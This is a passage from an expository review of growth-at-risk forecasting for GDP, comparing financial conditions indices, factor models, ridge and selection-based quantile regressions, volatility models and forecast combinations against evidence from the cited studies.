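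They next replace the factors with 43 individual US variables, using a prior that shrinks weak effects almost to zero. The clearest predictor of volatility is the yield spread between top-rated corporate bonds and ten-year Treasury bonds. In their central estimate, a one-standard-deviation rise in this spread is associated with 16% higher volatility. The higher volatility alone lowers the 5% quantile by about 0.26 standard deviations of the error. By the large-sample formula, including the spread would lower the expected loss by about 3.5%, but estimating its coefficient from 177 quarters would raise the loss by 1.3%. The net gain of about 2% would be hard to detect in any forecasting test of this length.

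### The release calendar

Unlike most macroeconomic series, financial series are available immediately and are not revised. Industrial production comes out about 16 days after the month ends, and household consumption about 30 days after. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues test how much this earlier availability helps forecasts, using data as first published. At each data release from 2005 to 2019, they re-estimate the factors and forecast growth in the current and next quarters.

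The financial factor again adds almost nothing to the global factor. A model whose only factor comes from nonfinancial series is very slightly less accurate than the other two. Having financial data early helps little because purchasing managers' surveys come out just as early and contain much the same information. The test covers only 59 quarters and one recession, and it uses financial data only at month-ends, so it may understate what daily prices could add.

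The pandemic was an exception. On 1 April 2020, the latest surveys and output figures covered February, before the lockdowns. Forecasts based on the nonfinancial factor had hardly changed, while those that included financial data had shifted towards lower growth. The slump was still far deeper than these forecasts implied, and the financial series had shown no sign of it before late February.

### Objections to the negative verdict

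Liang's main objection is that the global factor already contains the financial series, which puts a financial factor that must be uncorrelated with it at a disadvantage. She instead uses the Chicago Fed's index of real activity, which contains no financial data, and removes from the NFCI whatever that index explains. In quantile regressions for growth one quarter ahead, the remainder still lowers the 5% quantile significantly more than the median. This is good evidence that finance adds information beyond real activity, but it is in-sample, and she notes that few observations have a high NFCI.

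The economist Mark Gertler accepted the forecasting result but disputed the conclusions drawn from it. In most theories, finance and output affect each other within the same quarter, and the global factor absorbs that interaction. A variable can therefore amplify recessions without predicting them. Gertler also doubted that one index should combine prices and quantities of credit, since credit growth rises years before a crisis and spreads jump just before it. Even credit booms predict crises only weakly. In his data, a crisis followed 4.9% of booms and 2.8% of other periods.

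James Stock asked why the findings differed so much from those of Adrian and colleagues. Lucrezia Reichlin replied that the data could not be the reason, because she, Ricco and Hasenzagl had found similarly little predictive power with exactly the same data. She attributed the difference to how the factors were constructed. For a forecaster who has both financial and real series, much of this dispute is about what to call the factors. The global factor draws on financial prices as well as output and jobs, and the important test is whether the resulting forecast beats one from growth alone.

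### Look-ahead bias in an index

Forecasters who test the NFCI on past data usually take the version currently on the Chicago Fed's website. Each update of the index changes its past values, so the current figure for 2007 contains information from after 2007. Amburgey and McCracken (2022), in *On the Real-Time Predictive Content of Financial Conditions Indices for Growth*, identify several ways in which later information enters the past values.

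- The weights and other parameters come from the full sample, including the 2008 crisis.
- The dynamic factor model smooths. If the index jumps in one week and later data show that the jump was temporary, the model revises it away. A forecaster at the time had to take the jump at face value.
- Some of the inputs are ratios to GDP, and revisions to GDP, the variable to be forecast, enter the index through them.
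- Many of the series did not exist. The official method would have had 46 of its 105 series at the start of 1988.

The Chicago Fed has kept official vintages, or dated versions of the index, only since May 2011. For the years from 1988 until then, Amburgey and McCracken built 1,220 weekly vintages. They used 92 of the index's series and its creators' method, added each series only after it had two years of data, and re-estimated the parameters once a month. Their vintages have correlations of 0.90 or more with official ones.

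Joining the latest value from each vintage gives a real-time index, which has a correlation of 0.88 with the version published in 2021. The real-time index has a variance of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the 2021 version. In early June 2000, for example, the real-time index stood at 0.51, indicating clearly tight conditions, while the 2021 version gives −0.06 for the same date, slightly looser than average.

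Other studies avoid the problem in similar ways. *Reading the Room with AI* computes the index at each forecast date from the weekly releases available by then. However, it includes the index in every model, so its results cannot show what the index adds.

### Forecasts from index vintages

Amburgey and McCracken compare a QAR(1) with the same model plus the index, using GDP growth as first published. They make each forecast at the start of the second month of a quarter, when the latest GDP figure is for the previous quarter but the index already covers the current quarter's first month. Their "one quarter ahead" forecasts are therefore for the current quarter. The table shows the percentage change in average tick loss from adding the index. They use an expanding window that starts at 60 quarters, and the forecasts begin in 1988 and stop before the pandemic.

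| Version of the index | One quarter ahead (5% / 10% / 50% / 95%) | Four quarters ahead (5% / 10% / 50% / 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 version | −48.0 / −41.4 / 6.8 / 2.1 | −32.6 / −28.8 / 10.6 / 5.5 |
| Real-time vintages | −45.6 / −35.7 / 9.6 / 2.7 | −46.7 / −44.6 / 9.2 / 4.7 |

At the two low quantiles, the real-time index lowers the loss by 36% to 47%, and all four reductions are significant at the 5% level. At the median and the 95% quantile, it raises the loss. Adrian and colleagues found the same pattern in sample, and it is not a result of look-ahead bias.

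One quarter ahead, later versions of the index forecast slightly better than the real-time version, as expected. Four quarters ahead, the real-time version forecasts better. Amburgey and McCracken attribute this to later versions smoothing over turning points, which loses some of the signal that the index gave before a recession. The 1990–91 recession contributes heavily to this result, since the 2021 version did much worse than the QAR(1) around that time. If the forecasts start in 1992, the 2021 version beats the QAR(1) at horizons of one, two and four quarters before recessions.

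Gains this large also reflect a weak benchmark. Across 60 variants of the forecasting model, Amburgey and McCracken estimate that including past growth lowers the loss at the 5% quantile one quarter ahead by about 5%, while including the real-time index lowers it by about 41%. In the United States, then, a QAR(1) forecasts the lower tail only slightly better than a constant does. A model with more lags might do better, but probably not by enough to eliminate such a large gain.

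Short samples reduce or reverse the gains. With an expanding window that starts at 30 quarters, the real-time index still improves forecasts of the low quantiles. With a rolling window of 30 quarters, adding the index raises the year-ahead loss at the 95% quantile by 134%. The index has little effect on that quantile of growth, and the estimation error is severe.

### Testing nested models on revised data

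Amburgey and McCracken also had to adapt the significance test. If the index adds no predictive power, the QAR(1) and the larger model would give the same forecast if their true coefficients were known. Any difference in loss then comes only from estimation error, and the usual test statistic does not follow a normal distribution even in large samples.

A forecaster chooses coefficients that minimise the loss on mostly revised data but scores the forecasts on first releases. When revisions are predictable, slightly different coefficients would be best for first releases, so the loss on them has a slope at the true coefficients. A small estimation error then changes that loss in proportion to the error instead of to its square. Amburgey and McCracken show that the statistic can be normal in this case, and derive its variance.

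In simulations where the index had no predictive value, their test rejected the null hypothesis in 3% to 14% of samples, compared with the intended 5%. A one-sided test with a conventional standard error rejected it in up to 50%. Their p-values of about 0.05 therefore deserve some caution, while those near zero should be reliable.

Revisions can also make a correct model less accurate than a smaller one. In one simulated economy, the index mattered for growth, but a large, constant revision to growth made the smaller model more accurate on first releases. A factor may therefore contain information even if a model that uses it fails to beat the QAR on first-published data.

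### What the vintages settle

Amburgey and McCracken also forecast recessions. They score each model by the chance that it assigns a higher probability to a recession quarter than to an ordinary one, so guessing scores 50%. A model with growth alone soon loses its advantage over guessing as the horizon lengthens, and one with the 2021 index loses most of its advantage after a year. A model with the real-time index keeps some advantage for nearly two years. Amburgey and McCracken present this as a sharp contrast with the finding by Reichlin, Ricco and Hasenzagl that the NFCI adds little information about recessions beyond what real indicators provide.

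The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the only real indicator in their benchmark is one lag of GDP growth. Their quantile and recession tests establish that a financial factor beats lagged growth in real time, which is the comparison Adrian and colleagues had left unfinished. Neither set of tests includes a macroeconomic factor from employment, orders and output, so they do not show whether the financial factor would beat one.

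The Chicago Fed also defends its index, the NFCI, by saying that it gives real-time indications of changes in the Federal Reserve Board's own measure of how financial conditions affect growth. This shows that the two measures move together, with the NFCI leading, but it does not test the accuracy of any GDP forecast.

Policymakers have used the approach, though not on its own. According to *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026), the New York Fed designed the framework to update its forecast distributions between policy meetings. Newer versions centre the distribution on consensus forecasts, which reflect judgement, and use the model to estimate the spread. Judgement and the model can disagree, as in July 2019, when Federal Reserve staff saw risks tilted to the downside although their model's one-year distributions were "not unusually wide or skewed".

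### After 2020

The favourable results above are for forecasts up to 2019. When Amburgey and McCracken extend their forecasts to 2021, the accumulated advantage of the index at the 5% quantile drops steeply for both versions and at both horizons. They leave the pandemic out of their formal tests because a few very large errors would dominate the averages.

Chernis, Coe and Vahey (2023), in *Reassessing the dependence between economic growth and financial conditions since 1973*, re-examine the in-sample regressions of Adrian and colleagues. They confirm the original results on data up to 2015, but the key coefficients move towards zero when they add the 23 quarters through the third quarter of 2021. They also analyse ranked data, in which the slump of 2020 counts as the worst quarter but its exact size has no influence.

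One can read the weaker coefficients in two ways. A pandemic is not a financial event, so a financial index had little chance of predicting it, and the earlier relation may still hold for recessions that begin in credit markets. But growth-at-risk should cover both kinds of recession, because a forecaster can't know beforehand which kind comes next. A coefficient estimated on data from 1973 to 2015 also depends heavily on one financial crisis.

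### Several countries: factors or pooling?

US data include few crises, so data from other countries can add evidence about the tails of GDP growth. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues count two US banking crises since 1980, but 99 country-years of banking crises in 13 advanced economies between 1980 and 2016. A forecaster can extract factors from many countries' data, which adds information about current conditions, or pool the countries in one regression with common slopes, which adds no predictors but makes the coefficient estimates more precise.

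Pooling data across countries reduces the estimation error that makes tail forecasts difficult. With 100 quarters from each of 11 independent countries, estimating a coefficient would raise the loss at the 5% quantile by 0.2%, compared with 2.2% for one country. But recessions tend to occur in several countries at the same time. If the countries' contributions to the estimate have a correlation of 0.5 at each date, 11 countries provide only as much information as $11/(1+10\times0.5)=1.8$ independent ones, and the loss would rise by 1.2%.

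*Extremal Quantiles under Two-Way Clustering* (2024) estimates a pooled regression for 11 advanced economies that allows for this correlation, both across countries and over time. The regression relates growth 2 to 12 quarters ahead to a financial conditions index, current growth and inflation, at the 4%, 2% and 1% quantiles. Looser financial conditions are associated with higher growth in the short run but possibly with more downside risk in the medium term. One country with 150 quarters of data would have only one or two observations below a 1% quantile, so such estimates are possible only with pooling. The estimates are in sample and do not show whether the index forecasts better than past growth.

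Common slopes can also mislead if countries differ. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues find such differences when they estimate a separate model for each of the 13 countries on data from 1980 to 2018. Stock prices and the gap between domestic and US bond yields have sizeable effects on volatility in several countries, but the sign varies across countries. A pooled slope would average effects of opposite sign and could be wrong for every country. When they build a global and a financial factor for each country, they estimate the mean well but volatility and skewness very imprecisely, as for the United States. These estimates are also in sample, so the study does not test whether factors improve forecasts outside the United States.

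The implied volatility of US stocks is the most consistent predictor of the volatility of growth across the countries, though it is foreign to all of them except the US. By the central estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in it raises the volatility of growth by 6% on average, which lowers the 5% quantile by about 0.1 standard deviations of the error. With 156 quarters of data, the effect on that quantile would have to exceed 0.17 standard deviations for estimating the coefficient to improve the forecast. The average effect, which the prior has shrunk, is therefore too small to justify estimating the coefficient separately for each country. Foreign predictors like this one need coefficients pooled across countries to be useful, unless they have a larger effect on the mean. González-Rivera and colleagues' evidence for foreign factors comes from a stress scenario, not a forecasting test.

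*Investigating Growth at Risk Using a Multi-country Non-parametric Quantile Factor Model* (2021) models GDP growth quantiles for 11 advanced economies. At each quantile, it combines a linear regression with regression trees, which let a predictor's effect change with the predictor's value. A latent factor captures the movement that the countries share beyond what their predictors explain. Unlike the factors in an FA-QAR, it is a factor of forecast errors.

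The study examines how shocks to US financial stress affect growth a year later. Tightening moves the growth quantiles more than easing does, and after the 2008 crisis the effects in several countries are mostly on the left tail. In other cases, tightening and easing have similar effects of opposite sign. These responses suggest that US financial conditions matter abroad. Measuring how much the common factor, pooling and the flexible form each contribute would require forecasts from versions of the model that leave out each one in turn.

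Alessandri, Del Vecchio and Miglietta (2019), in *Financial conditions and 'growth at risk' in Italy*, study Italy alone, without foreign factors or pooling. They test a broad range of financial indicators on the turbulent years from 2008 to 2012. Spikes in financial distress typically preceded contractions, which agrees with Lissona and Ruiz's in-sample estimates for Italy. However, Alessandri and colleagues conclude that using this relation to forecast out of sample "is not trivial".

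## Factors against other ways of using the same data

Factors may not be the best way to use a large panel, even if it contains information about the tails of GDP growth. A forecaster can instead put every series into one quantile regression and shrink the coefficients, let the variance of growth change over time, or average the forecasts of many small models. Few studies test these methods against factors on quantiles of GDP growth. Most comparisons therefore have to rely on how each method performs against shared benchmarks, usually past growth and the NFCI.

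### Dense and sparse panels

The method that should forecast best depends on whether the panel is dense, with many series each carrying a little of the information, or sparse, with a few series carrying nearly all of it.

Suppose one factor drives growth, and each of 100 series equals that factor plus independent noise with the same variance as the factor. The best estimate of the factor from $n$ of these series captures $n/(n+1)$ of its variance, which is 83% with five series and 99% with all 100. A method that selects only five series therefore loses a sixth of the factor's variance, while a method that averages over the whole panel loses about 1%. If the 5% quantile of growth instead depends on movements in one credit spread that no other series shares, principal components will average those movements away, whereas a method that selects series may find the spread.

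*Reading the Room with AI* treats macroeconomic panels as dense, citing De Mol and colleagues (2008) and Giannone and colleagues (2021) for the view that the information sits in many correlated series. It therefore uses ridge quantile regression, which keeps every series and shrinks all the coefficients:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta,\gamma}\ \frac1T\sum_t\rho_\tau\bigl(y_{t+4}-\alpha-\beta y_t-\gamma'X_t\bigr)+\lambda\sum_j\gamma_j^2 .$$

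The LASSO penalises the absolute size of each coefficient, and ridge penalises its square. If two series are identical, the ridge penalty is $0.5\lambda$ when each has a coefficient of 0.5, and $\lambda$ when one has a coefficient of 1 and the other zero. Ridge therefore spreads an effect over all the series that share it.

This makes ridge a close relative of the FA-QAR. A regression on all the series is the same as a regression on all their principal components, and ridge shrinks the coefficient on each component according to its variance. Near the best fit, tick loss rises by about $f/2$ times the squared error, where $f$ is the density of the errors at the quantile. A component with variance $\mu$ then keeps a share

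$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+2\lambda/f}$$

of its unpenalised coefficient. An FA-QAR with three factors keeps the first three components in full and drops the rest, while ridge reduces them gradually. If the first few components carry most of the useful information, the two methods should give similar forecasts.

### Ridge regression on 123 series

*Reading the Room with AI* builds on Chi and colleagues (2025), who, by its account, found that ridge quantile regression predicted growth as well as deep neural networks did on the same large US panel. Its own panel has 123 monthly series from the FRED-MD database, averaged to quarters, and growth and the NFCI enter the models without a penalty. The target is average US growth over the next four quarters. The paper re-estimates the models each quarter on all data since 1973 and tests them on 70 outcomes, from the year ending in late 2008 to the year ending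 in early 2026.

The researchers chose the penalties before the test period began, using 92 earlier forecasts and a rule that favours strong shrinkage. The penalty was 0.56 for the 5% to 25% quantiles and 100 for all higher ones. The table shows how much of its coefficient a component would keep under the formula above, if forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The last row uses the penalty that best fitted the earlier forecasts at the central quantiles.

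| Quantile and penalty | Component explaining 20% of the panel | 5% of the panel | 1% of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile, $\lambda=0.56$ | 66% | 32% | 9% |
| Median, $\lambda=100$ | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Median, $\lambda=5.6$ | 30% | 10% | 2% |

So at the median, the chosen penalty removes almost all of the panel's effect. With the weaker penalty, the largest component would have about 12 times as much effect, which matches the researchers' report that the panel moved the central forecasts about 12 times as much with that penalty.

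They compare four models, and the table gives their average tick losses.

| Predictors | All quantiles | 5% to 25% | 30% to 70% | 75% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.630 | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.542 |
| Growth and NFCI | 0.630 | 0.467 | 0.761 | 0.557 |
| Growth and panel | 0.623 | 0.508 | 0.732 | 0.541 |
| Growth, panel and NFCI | 0.619 | 0.426 | 0.760 | 0.556 |

At the low quantiles, the loss relative to the model with growth alone is 0.95 when the panel is added, 0.88 when the NFCI is added and 0.80 when both are. The NFCI, a single financial factor, therefore improves forecasts of the lower tail more than the panel's 123 series do, but adding the panel to a model that already includes the NFCI still lowers the loss by 9%. At the central quantiles the NFCI raises the loss by 4%, so over the whole distribution even the largest model is less than 2% better than growth alone. Weakening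 the penalty at the central quantiles does little to change this, as it lowers the loss of the model with growth and the panel only from 0.732 to 0.726.

These gains in the lower tail are uncertain. The 70 outcomes overlap and contain only about as much information as 20 independent ones. Adding the NFCI to the panel lowers the loss at the low quantiles by 16%, but the one-sided p-value is 0.24. The result is also sensitive to a few early quarters. When the estimation data start in late 1974 instead of early 1973, which drops seven quarters around the onset of a deep recession, the largest model's loss at the low quantiles rises from 0.426 to 0.445, an increase of almost half the gain from the panel. Data revisions matter less, since the loss is 0.433 with the panel and growth figures available at each date.

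The average loss over the quantiles from 5% to 25% also gives little information about growth-at-risk, because with normal errors the 5% quantile would contribute only 9% of the total and the 20% and 25% quantiles together would contribute more than half.

### Which series the gain came from

The researchers also removed one group of series at a time from the largest model, keeping the penalty fixed. They did this to test something else, but the losses also indicate which series hold the panel's information. At the low quantiles, removing the 34 series on credit, money and interest rates raises the loss by 12%. Removing the 62 series on real activity raises it by only 2%, even though they are half the panel. The loss rises by 2% without the 23 price series and by 1% without the four market prices.

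Without the credit and interest-rate series, the loss is 0.480, higher than the 0.467 from growth and the NFCI alone. The other 89 series, which cover output, jobs, orders, housing and prices, made the forecasts of the lower tail slightly worse. The penalty had been chosen for the full panel, and a stronger one would have made the forecasts less bad. When the researchers used the earlier data to choose the penalty again for each reduced panel, they got the strongest penalty allowed in 19 of 20 cases, which left the remaining series with almost no effect on the forecasts.

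The panel therefore looks sparse across groups, because credit and interest-rate series matter far more than the others. Within that group it may well be dense, with the information spread over many correlated series. A factor extracted from that group would suit this structure better than factors from the whole panel. However, this evidence comes from one test period that begins with the 2008 crisis, when credit series would be expected to do well.

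Ridge is a poor choice for a truly sparse panel. By the formula, under the penalty of 0.56, a standardised series that is uncorrelated with the others keeps only 7% of its coefficient at the 10% quantile. The researchers found almost exactly this when they added a measure of disagreement among policymakers, which had improved the forecasts when its coefficient was not penalised. Under the panel's penalty, the coefficient shrank to a median of 7% of its unpenalised value at the low quantiles, and the gain disappeared.

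The 2022 study by Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, which covers both classical and Bayesian methods, found that shrinkage generally improves tail forecasts. The gains are particularly large for GDP growth when there are many predictors. An unpenalised regression then has the most coefficients to estimate, so some of the gain comes from how badly it forecasts. The gain need not mean that a large panel forecasts better than past growth does.

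### Selecting series for the 5% quantile

Adrian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-learning Growth at Risk*, take the opposite approach to ridge and select individual series. They measure how useful a series is with a quantile partial correlation. For a candidate series $X_j$ and a set $S$ of other predictors, it is

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}\bigl[\psi_\tau(y_{t+1}-X_{t,S}'\alpha_S)\,(X_{t,j}-X_{t,S}'\theta_{j,S})\bigr]}{\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)\,\sigma_j^2}} .$$

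$\psi_\tau$ equals $\tau$ when growth is above the quantile fitted from the predictors in $S$ and $\tau-1$ when it is below. The second bracket is the part of $X_j$ that those predictors do not explain, and $\sigma_j^2$ is its variance. A series scores highly if its unexplained part tends to be unusually high, or unusually low, just before growth falls below the fitted quantile. If the unexplained part averages one standard deviation above its mean before the worst 5% of months, the partial correlation is −0.23.

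Selecting series this way requires many observations. The sample partial correlation of a useless series has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt T$, and the largest of 120 such correlations would be about 2.8 times that. With 500 months of data, the largest would be about 0.13, well short of the useful series' 0.23. With the 167 quarters that cover the same years, it would be 0.22, so chance could easily produce a series that looks as good as the useful one.

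Adrian, Chen and colleagues found the same problem in simulations, where methods that select series did poorly in the tails of short samples. They therefore forecast monthly industrial production, whose growth has a correlation of 0.75 with GDP growth in their sample. In their main results, the method selects financial, labour-market and housing variables and capacity utilisation as predictors of the 5% quantile, and the importance of each changes over time. Financial variables still matter when the other series are available. The paper reports that the method's forecasts are competitive with those of random forests and volatility models, and that the broad findings also hold for quarterly GDP.

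They argue against a ready-made index partly because the NFCI is hard to interpret, as it also moves with the labour market and housing. Their selected model is linear, so they can split its forecast into separate indices for finance, jobs and housing, each of which adjusts for the others. This helps policymakers see where a risk comes from, but does not by itself make the forecast more accurate. They cite earlier papers for the forecasting gains from large quantile regressions.

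The evidence on variable selection with monthly data is mixed. Manzan's LASSO did better than ordinary factors in the lower tail of production growth, but LASSO did poorly in the later study by Kynigakis and Panopoulou. The argument for combining many series is stronger for quarterly GDP, which has fewer observations.

### Could changing variance do the work?

A model of changing variance can also lower the 5% quantile before or during a recession, without any panel. The best known is GARCH, in which the variance of the next forecast error depends on the last error and the last variance:

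$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=\omega+a\,u_t^2+b\,\sigma_t^2 .$$

With $\omega=0.4$, $a=0.3$ and $b=0.6$, the variance averages 4, a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If growth falls 6 points short of its forecast, the next quarter's variance rises to $0.4+0.3\times36+0.6\times4=13.6$ and the standard deviation to 3.7. With normal errors, the 5% quantile moves from 3.3 to 6.1 points below the mean, and the 95% quantile moves up by the same amount. If growth is also persistent, with a slope of 0.3 on the last error, the mean falls by 1.8 points, so the 5% quantile drops by 4.6 points in all and the 95% quantile rises by only 1.0.

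A model that uses only past growth can produce the asymmetry that researchers often attribute to financial conditions or factors. But its variance rises only after growth has fallen short of expectations, whereas credit spreads can widen beforehand.

However, a parametric model estimates the tails more precisely than quantile regression, since every observation helps to estimate the variance. If growth were normal with a constant mean and variance, an estimate of the 5% quantile from the sample mean and standard deviation would have a sampling variance of $2.4\sigma^2/T$, compared with $4.5\sigma^2/T$ for quantile regression on a constant. The parametric model roughly halves the extra forecast loss from estimation error when the assumed shape is right, but its quantile forecasts stay biased even in long samples if the shape is wrong.

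The direct evidence for GDP does not favour quantile regression over GARCH models. *Backtesting Global Growth-at-Risk* (Brownlees and Souza, 2021) compared GARCH models with quantile regressions on measures of downside risk, including the NFCI, for 24 OECD countries. Out of sample, the two methods forecast about equally well, and GARCH was if anything slightly more accurate. This weakens the case for factors outside the United States, where the NFCI describes foreign financial conditions, but the paper doesn't test factors extracted from each country's own data.

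### Factors whose volatility changes

*Risk in a Data-Rich Model* joins the two approaches. It estimates seven factors from 116 monthly US series and lets each factor's volatility change over time. For one factor, the model reads

$$F_t=c_1+\beta_{11}F_{t-1}+\beta_{12}h_{t-1}+e^{h_t/2}\epsilon_t,\qquad h_{t+1}=c_2+\beta_{21}F_{t-1}+\beta_{22}h_t+s\,\eta_t ,$$

where $h_t$ is the log of the factor's variance and $s$ sets the size of the shocks to it. High volatility can lower or raise the factor through $\beta_{12}$, and the factor can change later volatility through $\beta_{21}$. The shocks $\epsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ may also be correlated. If all three links were zero, a rise in volatility would widen both tails equally.

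With the links, tighter credit conditions can lower expected production and raise its variance together. The model's 5% quantile for US industrial production varies 2.7 times as much over time as its 95% quantile. Across the 116 series, the loadings on the seven factors explain 55% of the differences in this asymmetry. The factor tied to corporate bond spreads explains 38% on its own. The factor tied to consumption has some of the largest loadings in the panel but contributes almost nothing. Ranking principal components by variance is therefore a problem, because a factor can explain much of a panel's ordinary movement without helping to predict its tails.

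A simpler volatility model may produce similar asymmetry in practice. *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* cites a 2024 study by Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, who estimated vector autoregressions in which volatility evolves independently of the variables. The estimated tails were still asymmetric because past shocks to the variables and to volatility turned out to be correlated.

The paper's main comparison with quantile regression is in sample, but its appendix tests forecasts of four series from 2007 to 2019. The benchmark is a separate quantile regression for each series on its own current value and the NFCI. The table gives the ratio of the factor model's score to the benchmark's for the two measures of real activity, using the left-tail score that Eguren-Martin and colleagues use. A ratio below 1 favours the factor model.

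| Series and horizon | 2007–2019 | Forecasts to mid-2009 | Later forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, 3 months | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Industrial production, 12 months | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Consumption, 3 months | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| Consumption, 12 months | 1.01 | 1.09 | 0.91 |

Over the whole period, the model improves production forecasts by 7% to 11% and leaves consumption forecasts about the same. At twelve months its advantage comes entirely from the years after the crisis. One likely reason is that estimated volatility fell in those calm years and narrowed the forecast distribution, which lowers the score when growth stays near its mean. Up to mid-2009, a period with only 11 forecasts, the model did worse than the quantile regression for both series. A growth-at-risk forecaster would care more about the 2008 recession, where the simpler regression with a financial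 index did better at the longer horizon.

The test can't separate the contribution of the factors from that of the changing variance, since the rival has neither the seven factors nor a volatility equation. In contrast, for production, De Nicolò and Lucchetta's quantile regressions with factors clearly beat autoregressions with factors in the mean and a changing variance. But consumption is a closer proxy for GDP, making up about two thirds of it in the US, and the gain for consumption is close to zero.

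### Combining small models

The remaining option is to estimate a separate model for each series and average the forecasts. Each model has only one or two coefficients, so estimation error is small, and averaging reduces it further.

An equal-weight average of forecasts from individual series can be nearly proportional to a factor forecast. Suppose again that 100 series each equal a factor plus noise with the same variance as the factor, and that a one-unit rise in the factor raises expected growth by 1 point. Because of the noise, a regression of growth on any one series gives a slope of about 0.5. The average of the 100 forecasts is then 0.5 times the average of the series, or almost exactly half the factor forecast. If only 20 of the 100 series carry the factor and the rest are useless, the average responds to the factor a tenth as much as the factor forecast does.

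Equal weights therefore act as heavy shrinkage. The combined forecast rarely goes badly wrong, but it also rarely moves much when a recession is coming. The same dilution may explain why Phella's equal-weight average did worse than a QAR(1) for British growth, since almost half of her models left out the latest growth rate. Including past growth in every small model avoids that loss.

The method of averaging forecasts also affects the tails. Suppose two models forecast mean growth of 0% and 3%, both with normal errors and a standard deviation of 2 points. Their 5% quantiles are −3.3% and −0.3%, which average −1.8%. Averaging the two probability distributions instead gives a 5% quantile of −2.6%, because disagreement between the models widens the combined distribution.

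Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating Predictive Densities of US Output Growth and Inflation*, averaged distributions in this way across models built from a large panel. They gave each model a normal forecast distribution and tested whether that distribution matched the outcomes. The tests rejected normality in some respect for most individual models, but a normal distribution described the equal-weight combination for output growth well. The extra width from disagreement may partly explain this. The tests concern calibration, so they do not show that the combination has a lower tick loss than forecasts from past growth or a factor model.

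Professional forecasters also combine many series, each using some mixture of models and judgement. *Reading the Room with AI* uses the median growth forecast from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. With this median as the only predictor, the loss at the central quantiles is 4% higher than with growth and the 123 series. Adding the median to the model with growth and the 123 series, with the weaker penalty and a slightly shorter history, lowers the central loss by 6%, but the p-value is 0.52. At the low quantiles, adding it to the model with the panel and the NFCI lowers the loss by only 1%. The median of forecasts of mean growth does not directly measure their uncertainty, so it should help less in the tails than in the centre.
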